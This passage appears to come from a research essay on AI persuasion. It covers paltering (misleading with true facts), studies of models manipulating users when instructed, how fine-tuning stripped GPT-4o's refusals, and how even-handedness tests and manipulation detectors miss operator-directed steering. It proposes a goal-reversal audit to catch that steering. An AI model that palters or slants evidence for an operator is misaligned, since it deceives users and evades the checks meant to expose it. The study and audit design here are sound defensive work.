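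These models are several releases old, and their successors may behave differently. The safeguards may also be easy to remove. GPT-4o refused some of the harmful requests, but after Kowal and colleagues trained it further on harmful examples, it almost never refused. A campaign that trains its own copy of an open model doesn't have to accept the developer's rules.

### Misleading people with true facts

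With the accuracy instruction, only about 6% of GPT-4o's claims for the conspiracy theories were plainly false, down from 23% without it, but the model still increased people's belief in the theories. Costello and colleagues found that in the most accurate quarter of each experiment's promoting conversations, belief rose by 5.1 points with the instruction, and by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the two experiments without it.

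They call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. A model can stress a suspicious coincidence, leave out the context that explains it, or put two true facts side by side so they seem connected. Fact-checkers would find little to correct. In the same experiments, a second conversation that rebutted the false claims lowered belief below its starting level, but this kind of rebuttal only works if there are false claims to rebut. Someone would have to know about the five missing towns to correct what the campaign's assistant told the resident.

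An accuracy rule would probably weaken that assistant much less than it weakened GPT-4o. Fact-checks rated about nine in ten of the participants' conspiracy theories as false, so a truthful model has few true claims to support them with, whereas the assistant can cite real successes of car bans. On ordinary political issues, the *Levers* study found that telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so a persuader might lose little by not lying. In MindGames, the persuader often had to withhold true facts to win.

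Google DeepMind's evaluations with human participants cover both how a model argues and what it achieves. King reports nine studies with more than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India. The researchers tested whether an AI could influence how people behaved in simulated investment decisions and, in the health studies, which dietary supplements they preferred. Only some of the models had explicit instructions to be manipulative.

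The researchers measured whether the AI changed people's minds (efficacy) and how often it tried manipulative tactics (propensity). Models tried these tactics most often when told to manipulate. They were least effective at changing minds about health. Success in one domain didn't predict success in another, so a model that behaves well in conversations about conspiracy theories could still be good at misleading insurance customers.

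It is useful to measure both how often a model attempts manipulation and how well it succeeds, because attempts can become more frequent without becoming more effective. Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro found more attempts at manipulation than in earlier models but no statistically clear increase in their effect. Kowal and colleagues point out that the average odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled, but that the test had too little data to determine whether this was due to chance.

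But neither measure is designed to detect steering by the resident's assistant. A count of manipulative tactics would miss it, and the automatic detectors probably would too. An efficacy score would show that her opinion had changed, but a complete and honest answer could also have changed it.

### How to test for one-sided evidence

In late 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political even-handedness. Anthropic's test gives a model pairs of requests on the same subject, one from each political side, and measures whether the two answers are equally helpful and thorough. OpenAI's test uses questions on each subject in neutral and politically slanted wordings, and measures, among other things, whether the model covers one side more fully than the other.

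The method can be adapted to steering, but these tests would not detect it. Suppose a model slants its evidence for the campaign and would slant it just as effectively for the motorists' association. It treats the two sides equally, so it could get a perfect score for even-handedness while misleading both sides' users.

A test for steering should hold the user fixed and reverse the operator's goal. An auditor gives the model the resident's map and her question about what happened to shops in other towns. The operator's instructions are to win support for the ban in half of the runs and to win opposition to it in the other half. The auditor then calculates:

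slant = share of favourable towns when told to support the ban − share of favourable towns when told to oppose it

Takings rose in seven of the twelve towns with data. If an assistant ignored the operator's goal, about 58% of the towns it mentioned in each half would be ones where takings rose, so its slant would be zero. An assistant that mentioned only the towns that suited its operator would have a slant of 100 points. Chance also affects the measured slant, because most answers name only a few towns. If an honest assistant picked three of the twelve at random for each answer, 100 pairs of answers would be enough to measure its slant to within about 7 points.

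The auditor can then repeat the whole test without the map. The results might look like this:

| | Favourable towns when told to support the ban | Favourable towns when told to oppose it | Slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the resident's map | 95% | 15% | 80 points |
| Without the map | 75% | 40% | 35 points |

This assistant is slanted even when it knows nothing about her, and the map adds 45 points. That increase would measure how much worse an assistant behaves once it knows what would change a person's mind, which experiments on persuasion leave open. The test also needs no human participants, so a developer could run it on every new release.

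An auditor who compares answers with and without the map has to record which subjects each answer covers separately from which side its evidence favours. Even an honest assistant should answer differently when it has the map, because it can skip the buses and say more about the shops, so a difference between the answers is not enough to show steering.

An assistant can also slant its answers through its choice of subject. If the evidence about shops is mixed and the evidence about clean air is good, a campaign's assistant might describe the evidence about air fairly and never mention the shops. Reversing the goal would reveal this too, because an assistant told to oppose the ban would have no reason to avoid the shops.

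Costello and colleagues' experiment with the newer models was in effect a reversal test that measured participants' beliefs instead of evidence. Switching the instructions from debunking to promotion changed participants' final beliefs by about 40 points with Claude, Grok and Gemini. With GPT-5.2, belief fell under both sets of instructions, as it should when nearly all the evidence is on one side. The experiment doesn't show what GPT-5.2 would do on a question like the car ban, where an operator can ask it to argue either side without asking it to say anything false.

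Neither reversing the instructions nor replaying a conversation with neutral ones can detect a preference that came from training. To check the insurance company's assistant for such a preference, an auditor could swap the names of the plans and leave everything else unchanged. If the assistant recommends the company's plan when it has the better hospitals, and still recommends it when the swap gives those hospitals to the rival's plan, it is choosing by name rather than by the customer's needs.

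### Using a crux without favouring an answer

A developer could avoid the problem by forbidding its models to use what people say would change their minds, but this would make assistants much less useful, because people share such things so that the assistant will use them. For example, a customer who has explained that she must keep her current doctor would still get only a general comparison of three insurance plans.

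A better rule would have the assistant use the crux to choose which question to answer, then answer it without favouring a particular conclusion. In the resident's case, the assistant would use her map to see that it should look up what happened to shops. It should then report both the rises and the falls, whatever its operator hopes she will conclude.

A fair answer doesn't have to give both sides equal space. If takings had risen in eleven of the twelve towns, it would make that clear, and a fair answer about a conspiracy theory will usually be almost entirely against it.

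The rule is weak when there are options the user hasn't considered. An assistant could answer the resident's question about full car bans fairly and completely, but still steer her by never mentioning a weekend-only ban that might suit her better. According to Mowshowitz, under the new Model Spec the model should check with the user when it sees an opportunity the user might want. Here, that would mean telling the resident about the weekend ban, even if the campaign would prefer that she didn't know.

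The rule also needs an exception for people who want one side. If the resident is preparing for a debate and asks for the best case for the ban, a balanced answer would be unhelpful, and a one-sided answer can't mislead her about the balance of evidence because she asked for one. The campaign's request for the same case is different because she doesn't know about it. OpenAI's default allows both users and developers to ask for one side. A stricter version would let an operator do so only if the assistant told the user which side it was arguing.
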